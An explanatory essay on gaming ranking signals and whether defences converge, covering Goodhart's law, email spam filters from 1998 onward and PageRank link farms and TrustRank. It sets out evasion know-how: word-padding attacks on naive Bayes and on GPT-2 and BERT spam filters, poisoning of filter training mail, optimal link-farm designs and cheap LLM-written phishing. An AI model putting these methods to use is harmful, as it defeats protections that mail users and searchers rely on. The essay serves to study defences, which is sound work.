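# Manipulation of Quality Rankings and Whether Defences Against It Converge

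## What a ranking signal is and what it would mean for defences to converge

A ranking signal is a measurable quantity that someone uses to rank items by quality. Search engines count the links that point to a page, review sites average star ratings, email filters score a message's words and sender, and leaderboards for AI systems tally votes or test results. The target quality is what people actually want, such as a useful page, a decent restaurant or a message from someone they know, and no one has an easy way to measure it. Every ranking signal is a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for the target quality.

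A high place in a ranking is often worth money, so people learn to produce the signal without the quality. The ranking's operator removes or demotes the fakes it can recognise, the fakers change their methods, and the operator responds. Contests of this kind have run in email and web search since the late 1990s. It is an open question whether years of filtering bring the signal closer to the quality it stands for, or whether the fakers keep an advantage.

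### Why operators use proxies at all

Google has documented its reasons for using signals better than most operators. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023) describe signals as clues to characteristics that a person might take as signs of high quality or reliability. Their example is the number of good pages that link to a page, the idea behind PageRank, Google's original ranking method. Google admits there that its systems often can't tell from words or images alone whether something is exaggerated, incorrect or low quality. People more or less can. Sullivan (2020), Google's public liaison for search, wrote in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* that relevance and trustworthiness are ultimately human judgments.

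Google has about 16,000 outside raters who judge search quality, but they could not rate the whole web, which has trillions of pages that keep changing. Dividing just one trillion pages among them would give each rater 62.5 million, which would take more than 500 years at a page a minute and 2,000 working hours a year. The raters therefore grade samples, typically the results for a few hundred searches. Google uses the grades to check and improve its automatic systems, and no rating directly sets a page's position. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 719,326 search quality tests in 2023.

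Operators use a proxy only because they lack the resources to judge every item directly. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth makes the more general point that proxies let people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure.

### Manipulation and improvement

Suppose the owner of a recipe site pays fifty other sites to link to her carrot cake page. The link count rises but the recipe is no better, so this is manipulation, which means effort that raises an item's signal without raising its target quality. Now suppose she bakes the cake six times, fixes the quantities and rewrites the confusing step, and fifty readers link to the page from their own sites because the cake came out well. The link count rises by the same amount, but this is improvement, which means effort that raises the signal by raising the target quality.

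*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines the distinction precisely for systems that classify people. Y is a person's true quality, and Ŷ is the system's prediction of it. A person learns the rule and changes her features from X to X′. She has improved if the change causes Y to rise, and gamed the system if it changes Ŷ but not Y. Telling these apart requires knowing what Y would have been for the same person had her features been X′, which can't be determined from the features alone. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) reports a discouraging result from this line of work, that designing incentives for people to improve is at least as hard as causal inference, the general problem of determining from data what causes what.

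Operators need a rule they can enforce, so they tend to define manipulation by technique. Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. Its examples include bought links, pages stuffed with keywords, and white text on a white background. The older wording called spam a kind of web *content*; Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025) recorded the change in March 2025. The newer wording is closer to the distinction here, because manipulation is something people do, and the owner of an excellent page can buy links too. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google made explicit on 15 May 2026 that the same policies apply to AI-written answers in its search results.

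### The hope and the objection

By 2010 people were already making the optimistic argument that defences converge, usually with Google as the example. In this argument, each time the operator discovers a trick, it adds a heuristic, a rule of thumb that recognises the trick. The signal becomes a more complicated proxy, with one fewer gap between it and the target quality. If the operator keeps doing this, the gaps eventually close, and a page can pass only if it has the properties readers wanted in the first place. Writing a good page would then be easier than faking one, so successful spam would have to be good content, and readers would have little reason to mind it.

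The objection, from the same period, is that the operator lacks the resources to check every property that readers care about, which is why it ranks by a proxy. Google's systems sort through hundreds of billions of pages in under half a second, whereas someone who wants one page to come first for "car insurance" can put weeks of labour and machine time into that page. Manipulators can therefore devote far more effort to any given item than the algorithm can. So the operator targets the tricks that are common and easy to recognise, and knowingly lets the rare and subtle ones through. Those remaining tricks may become more lucrative, because fewer people can manage them.

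People who press this objection usually grant the operator two advantages. It makes the final decision on what ranks, and it can change the rules without notice, which can make a year's work on fake links worthless within a day. Manipulators can probe a secret rule by putting up throwaway sites and watching what happens to them, but probing takes time and uses up sites.

Google's final judgment over rankings now has limits. Google has a policy against third-party material that a publisher hosts mainly to benefit from the site's standing, such as a casino advertisement on a medical site. Google may impose a "manual action", a penalty that follows human review, on sites outside the European Economic Area. It won't apply that penalty inside the area, but may rank the material separately from the host site. Eligible sites can also take a dispute to mediation after asking Google to reconsider.

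Comparing effort per item is a good argument against simply assuming that defences will converge, but it doesn't settle the question. An operator can write one rule and apply it to a billion pages, which takes close to no effort per page, and manipulators automate as well. Convergence depends on whether faking quality still takes less effort than producing it after the operator has done everything it practically can. That has to be measured, and the answer could easily differ between email and restaurant reviews.

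Tighter rules also harm honest people. Some lose their place because of a false positive, which is an honest item that a defence wrongly removes or demotes. Others have to work to look honest. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* cites work showing that classifiers built to resist gaming force even qualified people to make burdensome changes to their features in order to get the verdict they already deserved.

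### Settling, containment and tracking

"Will the defences converge?" has at least three meanings, and a good deal of disagreement about spam comes from mixing them up.

Settling means the operator's rules and the manipulators' behaviour stop changing. Containment means attacks continue but the damage stays below a bound. Tracking, which the optimists of 2010 hoped for, means the ranking by the signal agrees more and more closely with the ranking by target quality.

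Settling can happen without containment. On a review site that has given up on fakes, every restaurant might buy as many false reviews as it can afford. If no restaurant dares stop and the operator doesn't bother to act, nothing changes from year to year, and diners learn almost nothing from the stars. Containment can also happen without tracking. A mail provider could keep its customers happy by working constantly to hold junk below one message in a hundred for a decade, even if its filter was no better at telling good mail from bad at the end than at the start. Tracking doesn't require settling either, since the rules can change every week as long as the ordering keeps getting better.

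A claim of containment also has content only if it specifies the bound, because the share of junk in a ranking can't exceed 100% and so some bound always holds. A claim of tracking needs to specify a rate, since an ordering that improves slightly each decade satisfies the definition but is no use to anybody searching today. Neth raises this worry about a theorem on proxies that describes only where optimisation ends up in the long run. Without further assumptions about the path, nothing follows about the rate.

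Google's own figures are fairly clear evidence that the operator's side of the contest has not settled. The company made around 3,600 changes to its search systems in 2019, by Sullivan's count, then more than 4,725 in 2022 and 4,781 in 2023. These totals cover every kind of change to search, so we can't tell from them how many were responses to manipulation. They also aren't evidence for or against containment or tracking, because they don't measure what readers got.

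### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind this is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that a regularity seen in past statistics tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The usual modern version is that a proxy tends to stop being a good proxy when it becomes a target. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, illustrates it with a Soviet story about a factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and soon produced large numbers of tiny ones.

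Several different mechanisms produce this result. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, so the top-scoring page is probably not as good as its score suggests.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy lie in a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as might be true of a page with a hundred times more links than any page on which the operator checked the relationship.
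- Causal: the operator's own intervention breaks the connection, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them and nobody has learned anything more.
- Adversarial: somebody whose goals differ from the operator's causes the collapse.

Manipulation of rankings is adversarial by definition, but adversaries often work through the other mechanisms, by adding noise or pushing items to extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish cases by the effect of the operator's incentive. In the case they associate with Campbell's law, people already have their own aims and manipulate the measure to serve them because they know that decisions depend on it. In the "cobra effect", the incentive itself produces the behaviour. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people started breeding them. Paid links look like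 an example of the cobra effect, because there is no reason to buy links for ranking purposes until a search engine ranks by links.

Versions of Goodhart's law that leave out the phrase "tends to" overstate it, because the strength of the law depends on how a measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest possible model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, in which huge values are vanishingly rare, the law is very weak. A high score overstates quality, but choosing a high score is still sensible. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous merit, the law is strong, and among the items with the top scores, a higher score goes with *lower*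 quality. Manipulation seems likely to produce thick-tailed errors, since most pages have no fake links and a few have a great many, but this is a guess that an operator would have to check.

Maximising a crude proxy as hard as possible doesn't always do harm. Neth works through a toy case with two good things, x and y, whose true value is x + y, and a limited budget to spend on both. The proxy counts only x. Maximising it drives y to zero and ends with a total of about 4.25, which is a clear loss for someone who began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who began with 2 of each, a total of 4.

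### A worked example

An invented example helps distinguish the three meanings of convergence. In it, 200 of 1,000 pages are good. The signal fires for 90% of the good pages and 5% of the poor ones, and the ranking puts those pages at the top. This gives 180 good pages and 40 poor ones, so 82% of the top pages are good.

Now half of the 800 poor pages start faking the signal, and 60% of those, or 240 pages, succeed. The signal still fires for 5% of the 400 poor pages that don't fake it, which adds 20. In total it fires for 260 of the 800 poor pages, about a third, up from one in twenty. The good pages have not changed, and the signal still fires for 90% of them. But the share of good pages among all those it fires for falls to 41%.

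The operator builds a filter that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly removes 5% of the good pages. The manipulators then study the filter and design their fakes to evade it (an adaptive attack), and the filter catches only 40%.

| Stage | Good pages at the top | Poor pages at the top | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fakes | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Half the poor pages fake | 180 | 260 | 41% |
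| Filter catches 80% of fakes | 171 | 68 | 72% |
| After adaptation, filter catches 40% | 171 | 164 | 51% |

The operator can retrain the filter on data collected after the manipulators responded. Suppose this restores the catch rate to 80%, and the manipulators' next adaptation lowers it to 40% again. The good share then swings between 72% and 51%, however many rounds pass. This is containment if the operator can accept a floor of 51%. It is not tracking, and it is not settling either, because both sides keep changing. If both sides instead stopped at the 40% catch rate, the contest would settle with nearly half the top pages poor.

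With everything else fixed, the good share depends on the catch rate after manipulators adapt, not on the number of rounds. A 60% catch rate gives a good share of 60%, and getting back to the original 82% would take a catch rate of 92.5%. A filter that catches less than about 5% of the fakes makes the good share slightly worse than having no filter, because it also removes nine good pages. An operator who reports only how a new filter does against last month's fakes is reporting the 72% figure.

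The share can rise in one other way, which is the one the optimists had in mind. Suppose that 100 of the 400 faking owners decide that faking no longer pays and make their pages good instead. The filter still catches only 40% of the remaining fakes, but the top of the ranking now holds about 257 good pages and 128 poor ones, so the good share rises from 51% to 67%. Whether owners switch depends on how the cost of a successful fake, including the failed attempts that the filter catches, compares with the cost of a decent page.

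## Email spam filters and the senders who adapted to them, 1998 to today

A spam filter is a ranking with two places, the inbox and the junk folder. Its signal is a score computed from the message, and its target quality is whether the recipient wants the mail. This varies from person to person, since an offer of contract programming may be junk to one reader and useful to another. But email has an advantage over web search because the recipient sees the message and can tell the operator when the filter got it wrong.

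### From hand-written rules to learned filters

By 1998 people could buy software for writing their own filtering rules, such as one that discards any message containing "Free Money". In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues argued that most users couldn't write robust rules, and that the rules needed constant adjustment as junk mail changed. They also objected that a rule gives only a yes or a no. Losing a legitimate message is usually much worse than receiving an extra piece of junk, so a filter should estimate the probability that a message is junk and discard it only when nearly certain.

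In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described spending about six months writing filter rules by hand before he gave up on them. The rules worked well at first. Checking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, they wrongly flagged more legitimate mail.

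Both works replace the rules with a filter that learns from mail the user has already sorted. The method is naive Bayes, which multiplies together the evidence from each word:

odds of spam = P(spam)/P(legitimate) × P(word 1 | spam)/P(word 1 | legitimate) × P(word 2 | spam)/P(word 2 | legitimate) × …

The first fraction compares how common spam and legitimate mail are overall. Each later fraction compares how often a word appears in the two kinds of mail. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each kind of mail. The assumption is false ("dear" and "madam" tend to appear together), but it means the filter only has to count words.

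Graham simplified the rule further by dropping the first fraction, because the share of spam in his mail changed so much from hour to hour. This amounts to assuming that spam and legitimate mail are equally likely. He then gave each word a probability p that a message containing it is spam, and the word multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). He counted every appearance in legitimate mail twice to guard against false positives, so a word found 100 times in 4,000 spams and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate messages gets a p of 0.83 instead of 0.91.

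Here is the rule applied to an invented message, "Sorry, madam: valuable investment", using the word probabilities from Graham's own mail.

| Word | Probability of spam | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.99 | 99 |
| investment | 0.857 | 5.98 |
| valuable | 0.823 | 4.67 |
| sorry | 0.082 | 0.090 |

The factors multiply to about 248, so the odds are 248 to 1 and the probability of spam is 99.6%. Graham treated anything over 90%, or 9 to 1, as spam, so this message goes to the junk folder. "Sorry" is strong evidence that the message is legitimate, but the other three outweigh it. A full-length message has many more words, and Graham used only the fifteen whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5.

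### Graham's results and his argument

Sahami and colleagues tried their filter on one user's incoming mail for a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly removed 3 of 177 legitimate ones. None of the three was a serious loss, since one was spam that somebody had forwarded with a comment and the other two were news stories.

Graham did much better on his own mail. In 2002 his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had no false positives. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reported a month in which 4 of about 1,750 spams got through. By then he had found 5 false positives among about 7,740 legitimate messages, a rate of 0.06%, though he thought the sample was too small to trust. These figures all come from one programmer's mailbox, which was unusually easy to filter because much of his real mail contained the word "Lisp" and hardly any spam did.

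Paul Graham argued that spammers could not escape filters that learn which words indicate spam, since they can get round any other barrier but still "have to deliver their message". Misspelling a suspicious word doesn't help for long, because the misspelling soon becomes even better evidence of spam than the original. To get through reliably, a spam has to look like the recipient's ordinary mail. Since most spam is a sales pitch, unlike most ordinary mail, disguising it means removing most of the pitch. Fewer people respond to a weaker pitch, and at some point sending it becomes unprofitable. Graham expected that sufficiently good filters would make spammers stop sending.

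This is a version of the optimists' argument about search, except that the manipulators give up instead of starting to produce quality.

One difficulty is that a message can link to its pitch instead of including it. Graham predicted that spam would shrink to a neutral sentence and a link, and one of the four spams his filter missed that month was a note from someone who had finished a homepage and wanted him to look. He replied that few people would click on such a link, but that is a claim about human behaviour, not filters. Phishing, in which a message impersonates a bank or a colleague to obtain a password or money, is a worse problem for the argument. A phishing message works best when it looks like ordinary mail, so the disguise doesn't weaken the pitch.

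The argument also depends on each user having a personal filter. Word probabilities then differ from mailbox to mailbox, so a spammer can't tune a message against one copy of the filter and expect it to work everywhere. Graham was much less hopeful about filters that a network shares among all its users. In 2003 the company Assurance Systems already offered to run a sender's mail through SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, and report whether it would pass.

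### A game between filter and sender

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between the filter and the sender. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, and it loses much more by blocking a legitimate email than by letting spam through. The sender gains a fixed amount for each spam email that gets through and loses some amount for each change made to it.

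On a logarithmic scale, a naive Bayes filter scores a message by adding up a term for each word, so the sender can calculate how far the message is above the filter's threshold and how much each possible change would lower its score. The sender's best response is to make the set of changes that gets the message below the threshold with the least effort, provided that getting through is worth more than that effort. Otherwise, the sender leaves the message alone.

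The invented message above has spam odds of 248 to 1, and the filter's threshold is 9 to 1, a gap of 3.3 in natural logarithms. In Graham's mail the word "shortest" had a spam probability of 0.047, so adding it lowers the log odds by 3.0. The message's spam probability is then 92%, just above the 90% threshold, and it still goes to the junk folder. "Mandatory" had the same probability as "shortest". Adding both words lowers the message's spam probability to 38%, and it reaches the inbox with its pitch unchanged. The sender has to know which words indicate legitimate mail in this particular mailbox.

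The new filter counters this by running the same calculation in reverse. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages a sender would have disguised as exactly that message, and adds their probabilities when estimating how likely the message is to be spam. This raises the estimate for messages just on the safe side of the threshold, where disguised spam would land.

Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary spam filter with one that anticipated senders' changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spams. When the sender could add up to twenty words to each spam, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the second filter missed 93. The ordinary filter also wrongly flagged two legitimate messages. The second flagged none, because a sender who disguises every spam no longer sends the kind those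 two messages resembled. When the sender instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the second missed 164.

A filter can recover almost everything it loses to an attack it predicts correctly. But the round ends before the sender learns that the filter has changed. It also assumes that both sides know each other's costs and that the sender knows every detail of the original filter.

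Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated play with a sender who kept adding whichever words currently looked most innocent. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values. Once spammers overuse an innocent word, it becomes evidence of spam, so they drop it and it comes to look innocent again. The filter contained the spam without the contest settling, but the simulated sender had only one tactic. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in a restricted version of the game, where every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but left open whether one exists in general.

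### How many innocent words it takes

A real spammer doesn't have the filter's word list. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how much this matters, using mail labelled as spam or legitimate by volunteers who used Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 from the following week, sent to different users. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. Neither filter was trained for an individual user, because the typical volunteer had labelled too few messages.

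Adding random dictionary words to a spam made it look more like spam to the filter, because so many spams already contained them. Common English words helped, but it took at least 845 of them to get the median blocked spam through. Adding words became practical when senders chose ones that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam, which anyone can find by comparing public collections of text. Senders who could also run test messages through the filter needed far fewer words.

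| What the sender can do | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Compare public texts, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| Send 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Send 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Each number is what it takes to get half of the blocked spam through, and the first row uses the best text collection for each filter. Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% fewer spams, but it was easier to beat with test messages. It put large weights on a few words, which made it accurate on ordinary mail but also gave an attacker more effective words to find.

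Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective against spam disguised with words found through test messages. Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam when it was disguised this way, and the maximum entropy filter blocked more than 99% less. After Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on data that included disguised spam, the filters blocked about as much of it as they had blocked of ordinary spam before the attack.

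This is encouraging, but the retrained filters were tested on spam with words added from the same lists used in their new training data. The result corresponds to the catch rate against last month's fakes in the earlier worked example. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they "assume (and hope!)" operators can retrain filters faster than spammers can find new lists.

### Corrupting the training mail

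Retraining gives senders another way to attack a filter, because they write some of the mail it learns from. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed early tests of this idea, including one in which a filter trained on tampered mail marked more legitimate messages as spam.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied the attack more systematically in 2008, using SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads and a method related to Graham's. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail, and that the attacker can send only messages that users will correctly label as spam. If such a message is full of ordinary words, the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail that contains them. This doesn't help the attacker's own message get through, but the attacker gains when the filter becomes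 so bad that people switch it off.

SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the training set, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined, and an operator who checked message length would probably notice them.

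A narrower attack aimed to make the filter block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In a test with 20 targets and 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time.

Nelson and colleagues proposed screening each new message before adding it to the filter's training data, by testing whether training on it made the filter do worse on a small test set. This identified every message in the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spams. It failed against the targeted attack, because training on a message designed to block one future email does not noticeably worsen the filter's results on past ones. They also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds automatically. That kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but nearly all spam then ended up in the "unsure"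 category, and the user had to sort it by hand.

### Signals that senders control less

A spammer can choose every word of a message but has less control over where it comes from and what recipients do with it. In 1998, Sahami and colleagues found evidence that such signals help a filter. Using words alone, their filter caught 94.3% of the junk in a test on stored mail, and 97.1% of the messages it flagged were junk. Adding 35 suspicious phrases hardly changed these results. When they also added about 20 other features, such as the type of domain the sender used, whether the message came through a mailing list and whether it arrived at night, the filter caught 98.3% of the junk and flagged no legitimate mail. Graham thought that another early filter had caught only 92% of spam probably mainly because it ignored message headers, the technical lines that record a message's sender and route.

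Headers are useful only to the extent that senders can't forge them, and email originally let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three sender authentication standards address this. Under SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check. DMARC lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails both checks. Together they make it much harder to forge mail from a bank's domain, but a spammer can pass every check with his own domain, so the receiver still has to decide whether to trust the sender.

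A sender's reputation, meaning its record of past mail, is a weaker basis for filtering when new identities are easy to get. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* (2025) counted nearly 19.5 million domains used in spam, phishing and malware attacks over a year, up from 8.6 million the year before. Attackers had registered more than 7.3 million of them in bulk, an increase of 177%. These are one consultancy's counts, but the growth suggests that attackers treat domains as disposable. An operator can respond by distrusting every new domain, but this also penalises honest newcomers. Paul Graham made a similar complaint about blacklists of mail servers, which wrongly blocked people who had picked the wrong internet provider.

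User reports come closest to the quality that filters try to measure. In 2002 Graham proposed giving every mail reader two delete buttons, one of them for spam, so that each deletion would train the filter. One person's report can count against a million copies of a mass mailing, which makes this a very efficient use of human judgment. But the labels are noisy. Lowd and Meek had to set their filters to flag 10% of mail labelled legitimate, and attributed part of that high rate to users mislabelling messages by accident, out of malice, or because they disagreed about what spam is.

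### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Spam still made up 44.99% of worldwide email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky's own telemetry (Kaspersky, 2026). Kaspersky also counted over 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments, 15% more than the year before. Interisle reported that spam had more than doubled since 2024, but the two companies' figures measure different things, since Interisle counts attack events and Kaspersky estimates a share of traffic.

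Neither figure shows how much spam people see. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing reports* give some indication, since the company's software blocked 554 million attempts to follow phishing links in 2025. At least some of those lures had therefore reached a reader, though not all of them arrived by email. A mail provider could publish the share of spam it blocks, but spam that neither its filter nor its users recognise would be missing from both the blocked count and the total.

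Language models let a sender put more effort into each message. A traditional spammer sent the same text to millions of people, which took little effort per message but made the spam easier to detect. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write over 600 personalised phishing emails to British members of parliament for less than a cent apiece. That gives email senders something like the advantage of a web spammer who works on a single page for weeks.

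The evidence on whether mail written or rephrased by language models gets past filters is mixed. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites studies in which traditional filters, built on keywords, sender reputation and other fixed features, performed much worse on mail rephrased by a language model. Rephrasing doesn't change a sender's reputation, so the loss presumably comes from the parts that depend on wording. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, however, describes a filter that was trained only on older phishing and harmless mail, then tested on 333 phishing emails written by a language model. It scored 91% on F1, a measure that combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Model-written phishing apparently keeps much of what filters detect in older phishing.

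Both results come from messages that researchers generated, so we can't infer from them what share of circulating spam is AI-written, or whether AI-written spam reaches inboxes more often than other spam.

Language models can also help defenders. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* tested two, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and found that they recognised phishing well without special training but had more trouble separating spam from valid mail. The deception in phishing is often visible in the message, but whether a message is spam depends partly on what the recipient wants.

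### How much leakage containment allows

Email has clearly not settled. Senders have moved from misspelled words to innocent padding to personalised text, and operators have had to keep retraining.

Suppose spam counts as contained when at most one in every hundred inbox messages is junk. At Kaspersky's rate of 45 spam messages per 100 sent, a filter would have to catch at least 98.8% of spam to meet that limit. The 1998 filter, which caught 80% in its live week, would leave an inbox that was 14% junk. Graham's 2003 filter would leave about one junk message in 500, but if an added-word attack got half of the spam through, the junk share would rise to 29%.

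A good filter can meet the bound comfortably on ordinary mail and miss it badly during a successful attack. The overall result depends on how quickly retraining ends the attack. With Graham's usual miss rate, a provider could let half the spam through for about seven days a year and still average less than one junk message in a hundred. Containment at that level is plausible for a large provider that retrains quickly and gets millions of user reports, and it is consistent with people still using email when nearly half of it is spam. This is an inference, because nobody in this record measured what reached inboxes from year to year.

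The case for tracking is weaker. Filters have improved on ordinary mail since 1998, but tracking would also require newer filters to hold up better against senders who know how they work. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters built on GPT-2 and BERT, two language models that read words in context instead of just counting them. One of its test collections was the linguistics mailing list that Dalvi and colleagues had used in 2004. Without an attack, the trained filters were about 98% to 99% accurate. When a few well-chosen words were added to the spam, every spam message got through in some tests, as in the 2004 test.

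## Links, search rankings and web spam, 1998 to today

A web page's owner controls all of its words, as an email's sender does. Search engines in the 1990s ranked pages mostly by their words, so site owners could raise their rankings by repeating popular search terms, sometimes in text hidden from readers. Links from other sites seemed harder to fake because other people had to make them.

### PageRank and the claim of immunity

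Page, Brin and colleagues (1998), in *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, described a mechanical way to measure how much human interest and attention a web page receives. Imagine a surfer who keeps clicking random links. At each step she follows one of the links on the current page with probability c, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of her time that she spends there. If the web has N pages:

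score of a page = c × (sum, over the pages that link to it, of their score ÷ their number of links) + (1 − c)/N

A link from an important page therefore counts for more than a link from an obscure one, and the more links a page contains, the less each one counts.

PageRank can be personalised by having the surfer jump only to pages that a particular user cares about, such as his bookmarks, instead of to all pages with equal probability. Page, Brin and colleagues called these versions "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". They reasoned that, to rank highly, a page needs a link from an important page or from many unimportant ones, and that buying links costs money.

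But a high rank can easily earn more than the links cost. The claim also didn't cover the ordinary version, in which every page receives a share of the random jumps just by existing, so someone who creates a thousand pages gets a thousand shares.

### What a link farm earns

Suppose a spammer owns a target page and k supporting pages. Each supporting page links only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and nobody outside links to any of them. Let t be the target's score and s the score of each supporting page. The target divides its score among k links, so

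s = ct/k + (1 − c)/N

Each supporting page passes everything it can to the target, so

t = cks + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second gives t = c²t + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N, and therefore

t = (1 − c)(ck + 1) / (N(1 − c²))

An average page scores 1/N. With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target scores about 460 times as much.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) proved in *Link Spam Alliances* that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. Without the links back to the supporting pages, the target would score only 128 times the average. These links return score to pages that send most of it straight back, which multiplies the target's score by 1/(1 − c²), or about 3.6. Weikum and Spaniol note in lecture slides that score arriving from outside the farm gets the same multiplier. Spammers can get links from outside by posting on unmoderated message boards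 or getting into a web directory.

The farm's 1,001 pages together have 1,001 times the average score, the same as any group of that size whose pages link only to one another. The farm therefore creates no extra score, but it puts 46% of that total on one page.

Two spammers can do better by cooperating. Suppose each has a farm of 1,000 supporting pages, and both replace the links from their target page to its supporting pages with a link to the other's target. By Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's formula, each target's score rises from 460 to 851 times the average, because the targets now pass score to each other instead of to pages that nobody needs to find.

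| Arrangement | Target's score as a multiple of the average page |
|---|---|
| 1,000 supporting pages, no links back | 128 |
| 1,000 supporting pages, with links back | 460 |
| Two farms of 1,000, targets linked to each other | 851 each |

The target's score grows roughly in proportion to the number of supporting pages, so a high rank mainly requires domains, hosting and the spammer's time. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina weren't worried about teaching spammers anything, because in their experience spammers already used all these structures widely. The farms that raise the score most have a very regular shape, which helps the search engine's operator detect them. A spammer who disguises a farm by adding links to other places loses some of the score.

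### Spreading a little human judgment over many sites

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, used personalised PageRank to defend against web spam. An expert checks a small set of sites by hand, and PageRank's random jumps go only to the sites that pass. A link farm that can't be reached by following links from those sites scores zero, however many pages it has.

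TrustRank relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones. A site divides its trust equally among the sites it links to, because people who put hundreds of links on a page probably choose each one less carefully. Trust is also multiplied by 0.85 at each step away from the checked sites, which Gyöngyi and colleagues called seeds. If one fully trusted seed has two links and another has three, a site that both of them link to gets 0.85 × (1/2 + 1/3), or about 0.71.

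Gyöngyi and colleagues tested this on the web as the search engine AltaVista had indexed it in August 2003, with several billion pages grouped into about 31 million sites. They wanted seeds from which trust could reach many other sites, so they ran PageRank with every link reversed. The top of the resulting list was full of spam because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of the web, onto their own sites. The team removed every site that no major web directory listed, which cut the top 25,000 to about 7,900. Gyöngyi examined the first 1,250 of those and kept 178 as seeds, or about one for every 174,000 sites in the index. Each seed had an identifiable institution or company in charge of it.

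For the test, Gyöngyi and colleagues divided the sites into 20 groups, from the highest PageRank to the lowest, each holding 5% of the total PageRank. They classified 50 sites from each group by hand, and 748 of the 1,000 proved usable. Under ordinary PageRank, almost 20% of the second group was spam, though it contained only sites ranked 87th to 751st on the whole web. The figure was 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

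The improvement was much smaller further down the ranking. Of the sample sites in the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. Those ten groups contained only 55% of the good sites. This weakness matters less because most people look only at the top results.

TrustRank has a serious problem with new sites. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they received no trust, and the method couldn't separate the good ones from the bad. It also fails when a good site links to a bad one. A spammer can post a link on a respectable message board, or build what Gyöngyi and colleagues called a honey pot. This is a set of useful pages, such as copies of Unix documentation, with hidden links to spam. When good sites link to the useful pages, their trust passes through to the spam.

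These results also come from a web whose spammers were trying to beat PageRank, not TrustRank. Once trust determines rank, spammers would naturally try to acquire trusted sites or links from them. The test couldn't measure how much of the improvement would remain if they did.

### How much difference a spam filter made

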